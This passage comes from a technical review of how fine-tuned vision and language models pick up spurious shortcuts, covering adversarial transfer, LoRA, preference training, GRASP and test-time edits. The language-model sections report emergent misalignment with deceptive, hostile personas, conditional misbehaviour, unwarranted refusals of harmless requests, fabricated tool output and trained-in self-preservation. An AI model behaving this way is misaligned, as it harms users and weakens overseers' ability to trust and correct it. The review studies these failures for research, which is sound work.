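Freezing the features limits accuracy, so Shafahi and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the old features:

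loss on the target task + λ · ‖z(x, θ) − z₀(x)‖

z₀(x) stands for the features that the robust source model gives image x, and z(x, θ) for the current ones. For the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a negligible penalty gave 89.1 per cent on unaltered images and 0.6 per cent under attack. With λ = 0.005 the figures were 79.4 and 17.6, which is as robust as the frozen network and seven points more accurate. *CARTL* (2021) found a similar pattern without a penalty. Fine-tuning the last few layers could improve both accuracy and robustness, but fine-tuning more layers kept raising accuracy while robustness fell to almost nothing.

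The amount of target data also matters. With few images per class, training a new final layer on frozen robust features gave the best average of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. With more images, adversarial training on the target task gave more robustness but took about three times as much computation.

### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on the background

A model that resists tiny pixel changes can still rely on spurious correlations, and the two kinds of robustness can conflict. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains the conflict with linear regression. If a model has weights θ, an attacker with budget ε can increase its error on any example by exactly ε · ‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q is the length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 attacker and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞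 attacker.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data, and that value is also the correct output. A model can put all its weight on the core feature or split it equally, and both choices fit the data perfectly. The attacker can add the following amounts of error:

| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Error from ℓ2 attacker | Error from ℓ∞ attacker |
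|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ε | ε |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71ε | ε |

Splitting the weight across two features forces an ℓ2 attacker to divide its budget between them, but doesn't hinder an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every feature by the full amount. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on it produces the right output, and either attacker can then shift that output by only 0.33ε. Adversarial training thus acts like a penalty on large weights, so it favours features with large values, as backgrounds often have.

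In practice a spurious feature predicts the label less reliably than the core feature, so using it adds some ordinary error. As the attacker's budget grows, the gain in robustness more often outweighs that error. In simulations by Moayeri and colleagues with two core and three spurious features, the share of weight on the spurious features rose with an ℓ2 attacker's budget. With an ℓ∞ attacker, it rose only when the spurious features were larger. The derivation assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits backgrounds better than it fits features like an object's colour.

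Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ResNets that Salman and colleagues released in 2020. They used ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds, to compare each network's accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own category with its accuracy on random ones. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than their ordinary counterparts. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7 per cent of its accuracy, while the one trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9 per cent. After linear probing on Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a wider accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

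Lower accuracy is a simpler explanation for part of this. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget gets only 56.1 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 75.8 for the ordinary one, and a network that recognises birds less well is more likely to rely on the background. But lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the ℓ∞ networks had lost about as much accuracy as the ℓ2 networks and generally showed a weaker effect, as the theory predicts.

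The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary ones did. But networks that are less accurate on ImageNet may keep a smaller fraction however they were trained. A better test would measure effective robustness, using ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy as the baseline. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation as well as background.

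A model can have one kind of robustness without the other because the threats differ. An attacker alters the image but leaves the correlation between background and label intact, so the background remains useful extra evidence. A shift that reverses the correlation makes that evidence misleading. To show the benefit of a shortcut, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class. When the test set had the same correlation, networks trained on more strongly correlated tints were more accurate, and their advantage grew up to fourfold under attack.

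This also fits with the better accuracy that Salman and colleagues found on new tasks. They used ordinary test sets, where backgrounds mostly match the objects as they do in training, so relying more on backgrounds would not have lowered the models' scores.

### Adversarial training from an ordinary source model

Most downloadable source models have had no adversarial training. Developers can add it during fine-tuning, but Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that this often fails. They tested six such models on five target datasets. With a constant attack budget, some models barely learned the target task. The attack made the inherited features less useful from the start, and on harder datasets accuracy stayed near zero for at least 25 of the 50 passes over the data.

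Their remedy is to let the model learn the task first. It trains on unaltered images for 12 passes, then the budget rises steadily until the 37th pass and stays at its full value. The table shows results for a budget of 4 out of 255, as accuracy on unaltered images followed by accuracy under attack:

| Source model and target | Constant budget | Gradual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 |
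| Swin, everyday objects | 80.0 / 57.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 49.2 / 19.4 | 70.1 / 19.6 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.8 / 1.6 | 90.9 / 74.1 |

The gradual budget improved accuracy on unaltered images in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, but the constant budget did better under attack in nine of them. The increase has to be gradual because a sudden jump from no attack to the full budget usually made the model lose what it had learned.

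A robust source model still has an advantage. On aircraft, an ordinary ConvNeXt with the gradual budget reached 78.4 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 38.0 per cent under attack. A ConvNeXt with adversarial pre-training reached 78.3 and 62.0 per cent, even with a constant budget. Ngnawé and colleagues did not measure reliance on backgrounds, so it is unknown whether their models also show the increased reliance that Moayeri and colleagues describe.

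Training against one kind of change may also protect little against others. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images partly covered by translucent geometric patterns. The networks were robust to new arrangements of the shapes but not to new colours.

### Pre-training against backgrounds

If the problem is the background, a developer can train the source model to ignore backgrounds directly. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (May 2026) proposes a method called Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP). It relies on an approximate property of CLIP-type encoders, that the features of a scene are close to the features of the object plus those of the background. The method has two stages:

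1. Cut an object out of its photograph and paste it onto K random backgrounds. A frozen copy of the encoder, the teacher, computes features for each picture. Their average, scaled to length 1, is the object's anchor vector a.
2. Paste the object onto new random backgrounds, and train a second copy, the student, to give every picture features close to a. The loss for a picture x is 1 − cos(f(x), a), where f(x) is the student's features.

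Averaging leaves the object's own features plus those of an average background. Since the average background is the same for every object, it can't help distinguish one class from another. The variance of the remaining noise shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

After this pre-training, the researchers froze the student and trained a linear probe on biased target data. In the harshest version of the test, the spurious correlation was 100 per cent, so the target data contained no counterexamples. The gender task uses people cut out of COCO photographs and pasted into stereotypical settings, such as women in kitchens. The control trained on the same pasted pictures as BAP, but with class labels instead of anchors. These are the worst-group accuracies for a CLIP ViT-B/16:

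| Task and correlation | Ordinary CLIP | Control | BAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95 per cent | 61.6 | 82.7 | 92.1 |
| Waterbirds, 100 per cent | 24.5 | 71.4 | 91.8 |
| Gender, 95 per cent | 23.4 | 73.8 | 75.7 |
| Gender, 100 per cent | 5.3 | 64.6 | 74.7 |

BAP performed almost as well when the counterexamples were removed, but the pre-training data had in effect already supplied them, because its birds came from the same collection as those in Waterbirds and the method had shown them on every kind of background. The fairest comparison is therefore with the control, and BAP's lead over it varies a lot. At 100 per cent correlation on Waterbirds, BAP led by 28 points when both started from CLIP weights trained on DataComp, but by only 4 points with OpenAI's weights.

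The anchors matter most for transfer to real photographs. When the researchers replaced them with two arbitrary vectors, one for each kind of bird, the model still got 90.2 per cent on the worst group of pasted pictures but only 11.7 per cent on a test with real photographs. With the original anchors, worst-group accuracy on two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal was more than ten points higher than with ordinary encoders. The gain over ordinary CLIP was 30 points in a test on real photographs of vehicles, where all the training cars were on grass and all the trucks on water. The pre-training had included other vehicles but no trucks, so the student had apparently learned to ignore backgrounds for vehicles in general.

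BAP needs objects cut out of their backgrounds, though not many. Using 50 objects, each on at least 16 backgrounds, kept accuracy within three points of the result from about 5,000 objects. Rough rectangular cut-outs lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.6 to 82.5 per cent. More fundamentally, the spurious feature must be separable from the object, so the method can't remove gender from a face in CelebA. The student also becomes worse at recognising scenes, so the method is unsuitable for tasks where the setting is part of the answer.

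### Copying a robust model on biased data

Large source models are often too expensive to run, so developers use distillation to train a smaller student to imitate the large model on the target task. If the large teacher ignores a spurious feature, the student might too. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested this with ImageNet networks as teachers and five kinds of wading bird as the target task. They pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of each training image, with a different digit for each kind of bird. The digits in the test images were random.

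The teachers ignored the digits and got at least 97 per cent right. The simplest students learned only to match the teacher's outputs. SubDistill, an earlier method by the same group, also matches the student's intermediate layers to the parts of the teacher's layers that matter for the target task. These are the students' accuracies in per cent, where guessing gives 20:

| Teacher and student | Outputs only, no digits | Outputs only, digits | SubDistill, no digits | SubDistill, digits |
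|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a smaller ResNet-18 | 90.8 | 45.6 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101 to MobileNetV4 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 96.8 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9 | 24.0 | 96.4 | 58.3 |

A student can evidently fail to inherit a robust teacher's robustness. On the training images the digit predicts the teacher's answer perfectly, so a student can imitate the outputs by reading the digit, without learning what a flamingo looks like. Matching intermediate layers gives the student more to imitate, because the teacher's features describe details of the bird that can't be predicted from the digit. But the way of matching them matters, as three other methods that match intermediate layers got only 24 to 31 per cent with the two larger teachers. When only half the images had digits, SubDistill stayed above 91 per cent in all three pairs, while matching outputs alone gave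 between 63 and 84.

Even SubDistill lost 30 to 38 points with the larger teachers when every image had a digit. Losses would probably be larger in practice, because Chormai and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point using validation images with random digits. A developer who didn't know about the shortcut would have only biased images for validation, where a student that relies on the digits would look perfect.

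## What shortcuts do language models learn in fine-tuning?

Large language models pick up shortcuts from fine-tuning data, as BERT did with word overlap, which HANS and PAWS test for. The effects can be broader than in a classifier, because the same model writes code, gives advice and refuses some requests, and a correlation in one small dataset can affect all three. Shortcuts are easier to study in classification because researchers can name the groups of examples and count the errors.

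### Dropping the smallest changes

Fine-tuning turns each weight matrix W_base of the source model into a new matrix W_ft. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, look for shortcuts in the difference between the two, ΔW = W_ft − W_base. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction vᵢ in the layer's input and changes the output in one direction uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the component's strength, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest.

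Suppose one number in a layer's input represents insults and another represents mentions of an identity. Fine-tuning adds 3 times the insult number to one output and 1 times the identity number to a different output. The singular values of this weight change are 3 and 1. Dropping the smaller component removes the new response to identity mentions and keeps the new response to insults.

Sun and Troitskii do this to every weight matrix of a fully fine-tuned model. They keep only the strongest components, add them back to the original weights and test the result without further training. They use Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B (the last number is the parameter count in billions) and test on CivilComments, MultiNLI, QQP and FEVER. In FEVER, a model checks claims against evidence, and supported claims tend to share more text with the evidence. They measure bias as the gap in accuracy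 between examples that fit the shortcut and those that break it.

The gap shrank in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with a loss of less than two points of accuracy. The reduction ranged from 23 per cent, for Gemma on MultiNLI, to 68 per cent, for the smallest Qwen on CivilComments. The abstract reports a fivefold reduction, but 68 per cent is about threefold. The best results came from keeping only 5 to 20 per cent of the components.

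Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free, and the truncation itself is. But for each combination they report the setting that reduced the gap most within the two-point limit, and they need group labels to find it. They also seem to have chosen that setting using the same data they report results on, which would make the method look somewhat better than it is.

The control experiments show that the order of the components matters. On CivilComments, keeping the weakest components instead of the strongest lowered accuracy faster than it reduced the gap, and keeping a random selection gave results in between.

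The experiments do not prove Sun and Troitskii's explanation, which is that fine-tuning puts broad task patterns into the strong components and weaker, less consistent regularities into the tail. They inferred this from the effect of truncation and did not directly examine what the components respond to. The singular values show no sign of such a division, since they look much the same for every dataset. They also fall off slowly, so keeping a tenth of the components discards most of the update, and part of the benefit may come from moving the model back towards its original weights. Sun and Troitskii accept that they cannot tell how much. Their controls do not include averaging the old and new weights, as in WiSE-FT, which would be a useful comparison.

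### A marker that predicts the label perfectly

In an artificial experiment, Sun and Troitskii put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in a training set, but no positive ones. In the test set, half the reviews of each kind had the marker. The fine-tuned model classified 51 per cent of the test reviews correctly, which is close to guessing. Its accuracy was 83 points higher on reviews that matched the training pattern than on those that didn't. The source model, which had not been trained on the marker, classified 88 per cent correctly, with almost no gap between the two groups.

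Here truncation could only undo the fine-tuning. As the researchers removed components, accuracy rose and the gap shrank. At 5 per cent retention, the model had nearly returned to its performance before fine-tuning, with 87 per cent accuracy and a gap of about 4 points. They say the marker was the only signal fine-tuning could learn. Strictly, the reviews still contained praise and complaints, but the source model could already recognise those, and the marker made it unnecessary to learn more about them. A developer in this position would do better to discard the fine-tuned model.

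Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, found that a model can learn a shortcut from a single word-sized token per text. They inserted a date at a random place in every training text of one class and fine-tuned with LoRA. Then they put a date into all 25,000 test texts. A model that had seen dates only in class 0 assigned 24,686 of the texts to class 0, and one that had seen them only in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1. The base model, which had not trained on the inserted dates, split the same texts 14,003 to 10,997. Grammar checkers and paraphrasing did not reliably remove inserted tokens, partly because they treated the inserted names and numbers as meaningful.

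### Does low-rank fine-tuning make shortcuts worse?

LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, with rank at most r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million parameters, while LoRA with r = 16 trains 131,072.

Even an update as small as LoRA's can learn a shortcut, because a rule such as "date means class 0" needs very little capacity. The problem is not specific to LoRA, since the marker on the film reviews misled a fully fine-tuned model just as thoroughly.

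The effect of the rank depends on how much of each text is contaminated. When Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted one token into half of the affected class's training texts, models fine-tuned with higher ranks relied on it more. Accuracy on clean texts hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. When the inserted tokens amounted to 10 per cent of each contaminated text's length, models with higher ranks generally relied on them less. The researchers suggest that a larger update has enough capacity to also learn the task from the uncontaminated half.

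Fine-tuning at a low rank can also preserve the source model's existing behavior. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned to be less toxic kept more of their original toxicity at low ranks, and that low ranks widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups in classification.

The rank of an update is a poor indicator of its bias. On CivilComments, Sun and Troitskii trained LoRA models with ranks from 16 to 256. Some low-rank models had smaller gaps than the fully fine-tuned one, but only because they had also learned the task less well. At equal accuracy, truncating a full update left a smaller gap than LoRA did for all three source models, though the advantage was smaller for larger models. They attribute this to LoRA having to fit the task and the shortcut into the same few components from the start, which leaves no separate tail to cut off.

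### Imitation and preference training

Developers turn a pre-trained language model into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. They then use preference methods to teach the model which answers are better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one, and KTO trains the model on individual answers marked good or bad.

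Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared the three on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted a pattern in either 10 or 90 per cent of the training data and tested on a wider range of questions. These are average accuracies in per cent, at 10 and then 90 per cent contamination:

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
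|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct answers contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, every correct answer lies between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a text, correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a text, answer always late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
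| Questions about a text, correct reply always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

A superfluous word or date did almost no harm with any method. The large losses came from training data that covered only a narrow part of the task, and SFT lost the most. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in maths and SFT is stronger on questions about a text, but they base this on the level of the scores, and the change from left to right is a better measure of robustness.

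The DPO models never lost more than about three points on any task, but this may be because training changed them less. SFT used nearly seven times DPO's learning rate and made three passes through the data instead of one. CLIP also seemed robust to a spurious tint when Cohen-Wang and colleagues barely fine-tuned it.

The test may also have missed some shortcuts. It scores whether an answer is correct, so a model that learned to add a pointless date to every correct answer would probably get the same score.

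### Accidental patterns in post-training data

Such patterns can enter the training data by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. A dataset gives examples of the behaviour but rarely shows when it is inappropriate. If the prompts happen to share a style, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever it sees that style. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something in the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

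Their search tool, SURF, finds such failures through questions and answers alone:

1. Describe an unwanted behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request.
2. Draw up to five prompt attributes from a long list, such as "is in Russian" or "uses technical vocabulary", and have a language model write a prompt that combines them.
3. Have another model score the answer from 0 to 100 for the unwanted behaviour.
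4. Draw the attributes of high-scoring prompts more often, and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Murray and colleagues ran the search on six commercial models from late 2025. For four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 75 final prompts produced an unwarranted refusal. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 1 per cent. These numbers measure how easily the search finds failures, not how often ordinary users meet them. When the researchers rephrased the best prompts 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, average failure rates for most behaviours were still in the tens of per cent, so the failures were not due only to the exact wording.

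Finding the cause of a bad answer requires the training data, which commercial developers don't publish, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model with public data. A second tool, TURF, finds training answers that resemble a bad answer and counts the attributes their prompts share. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested computer code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 per cent of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset.

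Another dataset, of maths problems, often used the typesetting notation LaTeX in its prompts and a Python algebra package in its answers. Tülu 3 cannot run that package. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths questions, without changing their meaning, made the model use the package 50 per cent more often and make up the package's output, which lowered accuracy. This behaviour persisted after later reinforcement learning that rewarded correct maths answers.

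The strongest causal evidence comes from questions about inventions. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data include about 250 examples that teach it to reject false premises, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model learned to reject true premises as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained it on different mixtures of data, removing the false-premise examples reduced the error, and so did adding questions with true premises. The added questions are counterexamples to the shortcut, like pictures of waterbirds on land for a classifier that relies on the background.

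Their ablations covered only the supervised stage and single questions. Preliminary tests suggested that later reinforcement learning can either weaken or strengthen these habits.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a spurious correlation because every training example combines the task of writing insecure code with the persona of someone who hides the flaws on purpose, and they occur together only because of how the dataset was made. Fine-tuning on these examples does not separate the two, so it makes the persona more likely in answers to every prompt,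 including those unrelated to code.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account. When they presented the same code as teaching material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The persona appears to come from pre-training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning and found that it strengthened existing features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. When they strengthened single features by hand in an ordinary model, up to 62 per cent of its answers became misaligned. The web documents that activated these features most were often stories about villains and domination. The shortcut therefore comes from both the source model, which supplies the persona, and the target data, which tie it to the task.

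*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' argument that training finds the broad solution because it is easier to learn than the narrow one, which would be a case of simplicity bias.

### Removing part of the gradient

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, tries to keep the task and drop the persona:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each matrix that LoRA changes, find the strongest component of the update, with directions u and v.
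3. Discard that model and fine-tune again from the start. At each step, subtract from the gradient g its part along this component: g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The source model's own use of the direction stays intact. Fine-tuning just cannot add to it.

The method works only if the strongest component really is the unwanted property. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this holds approximately under three assumptions. The property must push the weights in the same direction in every example, the task must push them in many directions of similar strength, and the push from the property must be stronger. If u_S and v_S are the property's true directions, then

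|uᵀu_S| · |vᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (α√r) − noise

Here α is the average strength of the property's push, ‖μ‖ is the average strength of the task's push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. The noise shrinks as the dataset grows. If the property pushes four times as hard as the task and the task spreads over 25 directions, the bound is 1 − 2/(4 × 5) = 0.9, close to a perfect match of 1.

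The main alternative is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. It identifies directions in the model's activations (the numbers that pass between layers) that represent an unwanted concept, and deletes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. CAFT finds candidate directions either by principal component analysis (PCA) or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable features. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give these results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters, in per cent. Here success at the task means writing vulnerable code, which the original model did 39.9 per cent of the time:

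| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5 | not given | 84.8 |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | not given | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

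GRASP kept nearly all of the narrow skill and removed the measured misbehaviour. The original rate of misbehaviour was lower than 59.1 per cent, because that figure includes incoherent answers. The CAFT scores appear to come from the published work, so the runs may differ in other ways.

The second test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and training data full of subtly wrong medical advice. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent, and the model followed the style of the medical data as closely as before. Deleting the direction from the activations only after training lowered the rate to 0.3 per cent, but the model then refused 65 of 800 general questions and followed the medical style much less closely.

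The third test is closer to ordinary practice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70 per cent of it from posts classified as right-leaning and the rest neutral. On unrelated political questions, the probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 33.6 to 47.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 39.7 per cent with GRASP. The researchers stress that GRASP also improved the content of the advice, which scored 0.99 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the original model scored 1.69, so it did better than both fine-tuned versions on both measures.

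### Strong components or weak ones?

GRASP looks for the unwanted property in the strongest component of the update, and Sun and Troitskii look for it in the weakest. Both can be right, because their data differ. The malicious persona is present in every example of insecure code and pushes the model in the same direction. In CivilComments, most comments mention no identity, and the link between identities and toxicity is weak, so the task probably dominates the update. The marker planted on the film reviews is more like the persona, and dropping the weak components there had no selective effect.

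Removing the wrong components could do harm. On CivilComments, removing the strong ones ruined accuracy. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the strongest component before removing it, so the method still requires human judgement even though it needs no labels.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, but removing them from the gradient instead left it at 26.6 per cent.

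The source of the directions may explain this. GRASP takes them from a fine-tuning update, one pair for each matrix, whereas the Qwen study takes them from the model before fine-tuning. GRASP's control is consistent with this explanation. It used a labelled direction taken from activations, and with gradient projection the misalignment returned during the second pass, apparently because the model learned to encode the persona in other ways.

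The zero per cent result may also overstate GRASP's success. In the insecure-code test, the 800 answers came from eight general questions asked 100 times each. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its training data. Mixing in good data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, stopped the misbehaviour from appearing in general tests but not on such prompts. *ContextLift* (2026) also treats this conditional form as a spurious correlation. A more convincing test would try GRASP on prompts that look like the insecure-code data but ask for something else.

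### Changing the input instead of the model

Users of a commercial model usually cannot retrain it or see its weights. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) edits the input instead of changing the model. If the shortcut is gender, an editor produces two versions of a biography that differ only in whether the subject is a man or a woman. The model classifies both, and the method averages the predicted probabilities.

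Their analysis shows what the average can and cannot repair. Suppose the shortcut s affects the text independently of the relevant content once the label is known. Then, in log-odds, the model's prediction is the correct one plus a constant:

λ(s) = ln [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)]

Suppose 95 per cent of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95 per cent of the paralegals are women. The constant is then ln 19 = 2.94 for a man and −2.94 for a woman. A biography whose content alone gives a 70 per cent chance of "attorney" gets 98 per cent in the male version and 11 per cent in the female one. The average is 54 per cent, whichever version was the original. Gender therefore no longer affects the score, and a biography with stronger evidence for "attorney" still gets a higher one, but the probability is 54 per cent when it should be 70.

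Better weights can correct the probability. The ideal weight for each version is how often that gender occurred with such content in training. Matton and colleagues estimate it from the probability the model assigns to the edited text. This estimate can be wrong if the model's probabilities do not reflect the fine-tuning data, so they use a set of checks to choose between estimated and equal weights.

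They fine-tuned six models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data with a 95 per cent correlation and reversed it in the test. In one task the model judged whether a maths solution was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion. The other task was to tell attorneys from paralegals. The table gives AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a score near zero means that the model ranks almost everything the wrong way round. The fine-tuned models had learned to predict both the text and the label:

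| Model | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no edits | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Fine-tuned, with edits | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data, no edits | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| Not fine-tuned, no edits | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Not fine-tuned, with edits | 0.609 | 0.792 |

Edits did about as well here as retraining on balanced data. But when fine-tuning covered only the labels, retraining on balanced data was clearly better for maths, at 0.791 against 0.676 for edits.

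The models in the fourth row inherited their shortcut. Without any fine-tuning on biased data, they already followed the user's opinion so closely that they scored 0.113. Edits also helped these models, because edits work the same way wherever the shortcut came from.

### Predicting side effects

These repairs would be easier if developers could predict what a model will learn from a dataset. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how far this is possible. They fine-tuned three models on each of 24 traits separately, such as cooperation, risk-taking and sycophancy, with 50 example answers per trait, and measured how each run changed the other 23 traits. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version before post-training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

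Some side effects were alarming. Training for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests in all three models, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Across all the methods used to bring out a trait, the typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended effect.

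Hunter and colleagues then compared ways to predict the side effects of fine-tuning, using rank correlation with the measured results:

| Prediction based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A written instruction to show the trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of training on the other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, best version | 0.35 |
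| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

The third row does not use the trained trait, so much of the change occurs regardless of what the data are meant to teach. In Qwen3.5-9B, this common drift was towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits. Fine-tuning apparently undoes some of the post-training and restores older tendencies.

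Hunter and colleagues told Claude to assume that fine-tuning mainly teaches spurious surface features such as warmth or length, but its forecasts did not improve. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since Claude may have applied it badly. The researchers acknowledge that the example answers never showed one trait alone, so some side effects may come from correlations in the data and others from the way the model links traits. They also ran each combination only once.

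### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | Knowledge needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping weak components | None to run it, but group labels to choose how many to keep | Weights before and after fine-tuning |
| GRASP | None by name, but the property must dominate the update | Weights, training data and two training runs |
| CAFT | Which internal directions represent the unwanted concept | Weights, activations and training data |
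| Counterfactual edits | The shortcut and all its possible values | The model's predicted probabilities and an editor |
| SURF | A description of the unwanted behaviour | The model's answers |
| TURF | One example of the failure | The full post-training data |
| Best forecast of side effects | Results of the same training on other models | Training and testing of those models |

Methods that don't need a named shortcut rely instead on an assumption about whether it is weaker or stronger than the task. Counterfactual edits don't require this assumption, but they suit shortcuts with a few definite values, such as gender or a stated opinion. It is hard to see how an editor would rewrite a coding request to remove a malicious persona that exists only in the model.

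Searching the training data can supply some of the missing knowledge. *UNMASK* has a language model read batches of training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns that the task does not logically require. Each proposal includes a short computer expression that is true or false for any text, so a developer can check which examples contain the pattern. This could find a planted date or an overused "elucidate", but a persona or a political slant would be harder to capture in such an expression.

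## Do medical models inherit shortcuts from pre-trained encoders?

Hospitals rarely have enough labelled images to train a network from scratch, so many medical classifiers consist of a small final layer on top of a pre-trained encoder. Pathology encoders process small patches of a tissue slide, and the largest were trained on millions of slides.

Laboratories cut tissue into thin sections, stain them and scan the slides. Each step varies between laboratories and leaves traces in the pixels, much as cameras and file compression do in ordinary photographs. Hospitals also treat different patients. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of slides from a cancer centre, where 80 per cent are malignant, and a screening clinic, where 20 per cent are. A classifier that recognises only the scanner can get 80 per cent of these slides right, but it is useless at a third hospital.

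TCGA, a large public collection of cancer slides, has an extreme version of this problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in TCGA stands for one hospital's samples of one type of cancer. A model that can recognise the site from the pixels can therefore predict the cancer type without recognising the cancer itself.

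### How strongly the features reveal the hospital

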